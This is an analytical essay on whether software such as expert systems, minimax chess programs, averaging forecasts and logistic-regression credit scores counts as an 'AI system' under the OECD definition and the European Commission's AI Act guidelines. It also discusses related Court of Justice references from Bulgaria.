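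Taken literally, this test would let the maker of a neural network argue that it isn't an AI system because it performs poorly. Share prices, for example, are hard to predict, and even an expensive network may do no better than the historical average. The Commission surely didn't intend to exclude such systems. The problem doesn't arise under the OECD's definition, which doesn't depend on how good the outputs are.

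Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The European Commission excludes programs that rely on them because they apply predefined rules instead of learning from data, and because they may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. The first reason would also exclude expert systems, which the Commission counts as AI. The second relies partly on adaptiveness, which the Commission treats as optional.

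The remaining group consists of systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established calculations. In one of the Commission's examples, a machine-learning model approximates the behaviour of clouds or turbulence so that a physics-based weather forecast runs faster. In another, a model predicts traffic on a satellite network and allocates power and bandwidth accordingly. The Commission excludes these systems because, in its view, any self-adjustment improves their computational performance and doesn't change how they make decisions "in an intelligent way".

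The Commission also treats long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This is a weak sign, because expert systems have been around since the 1970s and the Commission includes them in the definition.

Excluding the optimisation group is hard to reconcile with the shared reading of inference. The weather model learns from data how to produce its estimates, which is what both bodies say inference in the building phase involves. Its exclusion could be defended on the grounds that the learned part is only a component and people wrote the physics. That defence is weaker for the satellite model, because its predictions determine who gets bandwidth.

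### Four borderline programs

The table compares the likely result for four programs under the OECD's explanation and the Commission's guidelines.

| Program | OECD | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expert system | AI system | AI system, with some exceptions |
| Minimax chess program | AI system | Not an AI system |
| Forecast from last week's average temperature | No clear answer | Not an AI system |
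| Logistic-regression credit score | Probably an AI system | Disputed |

The Commission does not exclude all rule-based software. Suppose an expert system has one rule linking fever and a cough to a chest infection, and another linking a chest infection and low blood oxygen to an urgent X-ray. For a patient with all three symptoms, the program combines the rules and recommends an X-ray, although nobody wrote a rule linking those symptoms directly to that advice. The Commission calls early diagnostic systems of this kind a "prominent example" of AI systems based on encoded knowledge.

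Later in the guidelines, however, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that can't handle the complexity a self-driving car faces. It may mean products that only look up an answer, but it doesn't explain how to tell these from expert systems that reason.

A minimax chess program calculates its possible moves and the opponent's replies, then scores the resulting positions with a formula that programmers wrote. If move A allows replies scored +3 or −5 for the program, and move B allows replies scored +1 or 0, the program plays B, because B's worst score is 0 and A's is −5. This method assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Real programs apply the same principle many moves ahead.

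The European Commission excludes this kind of program, which it gives as its example of a classical heuristic. The OECD lists "game-playing systems" among its examples of systems with explicit objectives. That list illustrates objectives rather than the limits of the definition, but the OECD also treats Deep Blue, which worked in much the same way, as AI. This is the clearest conflict between the two bodies. The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its own list of logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which includes "search and optimisation methods".

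A program can forecast tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's daily temperatures. If those were 14, 15, 13, 16, 17, 15 and 15 degrees, it predicts 15. The European Commission calls this a simple prediction system and excludes it from the definition of AI.

The OECD's explanation doesn't settle whether a program that predicts using an average counts as AI. The program turns an input into a prediction, which looks like inference in the use phase, but a person fixed the formula in advance without using the data. The OECD's closest example is "simple classifiers", but a classifier sorts things into categories, which an average does not do.

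Logistic regression produces a classifier. To assess a loan applicant, a lender multiplies facts such as income and past late payments by weights and adds the results to get a number z. It converts z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a z of 0 gives 50% and a z of −2 gives about 12%. People choose the formula, but training sets the weights by fitting them to past loans. The OECD's "simple classifiers" probably include logistic regression, but it is much less clear whether the Commission's definition does.

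### The dispute over regression

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines is unclear about whether regression models are excluded. The European Commission excludes systems used to accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Grammatically, regression is an example of an established method, and the excluded software is whatever accelerates or approximates it. But the Commission adds in the next sentence that "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing, which suggests that it meant to exclude regression models themselves.

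Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, identifies two problems with the paragraph. First, under Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so a model can't have that capacity and still do only basic data processing. Second, it isn't clear why regression models appear in the paragraph, since they generally have nothing to do with accelerating optimisation methods. Fitting a regression is an optimisation problem, because training looks for the weights with the smallest error, but the same is true of other machine-learning models.

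The answer matters because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders often use logistic regression for it. The listing doesn't settle the question, since it applies only to software that is already an AI system. According to Poretschkin, industry representatives repeatedly told the Commission during its consultation that they doubted whether logistic regression was AI. Lenders and credit agencies have an obvious interest in that view, since they would avoid the Act's high-risk duties if it weren't. However, a 2022 Council draft listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final Act doesn't include that list, and either side could use its removal as an argument.

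Poretschkin proposes sorting systems by how much the data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | Can it infer under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Fixed rules, averages | No |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Plain logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which ready-made structure to use | Regression with automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
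| 3 | The structure itself | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | Also the features the system relies on | Neural networks | Yes |

The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it doesn't put expert systems at Level 0. The Act's threshold lies above Level 1 if paragraph 42 excludes regression models, but Level 1 is enough if fitting the weights counts as deriving a model from data. The Act seems to support the second reading better, because Recital 12 refers to deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and a fitted regression is a model in the ordinary statistical sense.

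To test the scale, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, both with logistic regression. For the first, a decision tree divided incomes and other figures into bands, and an automated procedure selected the variables. For the second, people did both by hand with the help of statistical tables.

The scorecards performed almost identically. Each ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't about 85% of the time. A single payment 30 to 59 days late lowered an applicant's score by 13 points on one card and 14 on the other. Yet the automated version is at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1.

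On the exclusionary reading, a lender could therefore escape the high-risk rules by having its staff draw the income bands, and rejected applicants would hardly notice the difference. Poretschkin argues that minor edits, such as merging two similar bands, would leave the system at Level 3, while replacing the machine's bands entirely would lower its level. This depends on Poretschkin's rule that the most data-driven step determines the level of the whole system, which neither the Act nor the Commission states. But the comparison does show that looking only at the final regression model can be misleading.

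A credit score outside the AI Act would still be subject to other rules. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender "draws strongly on" the score, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a later reference to the Court. This applies whether or not the scoring software is an AI system.

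### Did the OECD invite a narrower definition?

A defender of the Commission can point to the OECD's remark that regulators may need "additional criteria" in specific contexts. On this view, the Commission can leave out a chess program without contradicting the OECD, because the OECD offered a broad definition that lawmakers could narrow.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the EU broke with the OECD, but a less convincing defence of the exclusions themselves. The Commission presents them as explaining what Article 3(1) already means, and it has no power to add criteria to the Act through non-binding guidelines. The exclusions also apply in every context, from hiring to satellite networks, whereas the OECD was talking about specific contexts. The Act already narrows its reach by context, since most of its duties depend on what a system is for. If the exclusions are in fact additional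 criteria, the Act and the OECD definition don't cover the same software.

### Two references from Bulgaria

The Sofia District Court has sent the Court of Justice two requests containing the first questions that court has received about the AI Act. In the first, a mobile operator sued a customer for unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the operator's automatic billing system fell under the Act (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025).

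The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions, listed in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). They concern consumer law and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Several mention an "Article 3(1)", but it belongs to one of two consumer directives, not the AI Act. The court did not ask what an AI system is, although software that calculates a bill from a fixed tariff looks like basic data processing.

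The same court sent a further request in the billing dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because it contained too little information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Smith (2026) reports in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that the original request was still awaiting a decision in May 2026, and argues that neither it nor the other Bulgarian case, C-245/25, could yet succeed under Article 86.

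C-245/25 bears more directly on the definition. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system when it helps an expert write a report for a judge. Only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system, so the Court of Justice could use the case to interpret Article 3(1), even though none of the ten questions mentions it.

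EU Law Radar, which lists the case as pending, notes that the relevant high-risk category covers software used by or for a judicial authority, and that a court-appointed expert is not such an authority. If the judges read the category that literally, they can also answer the question without deciding whether the accident simulator is an AI system.
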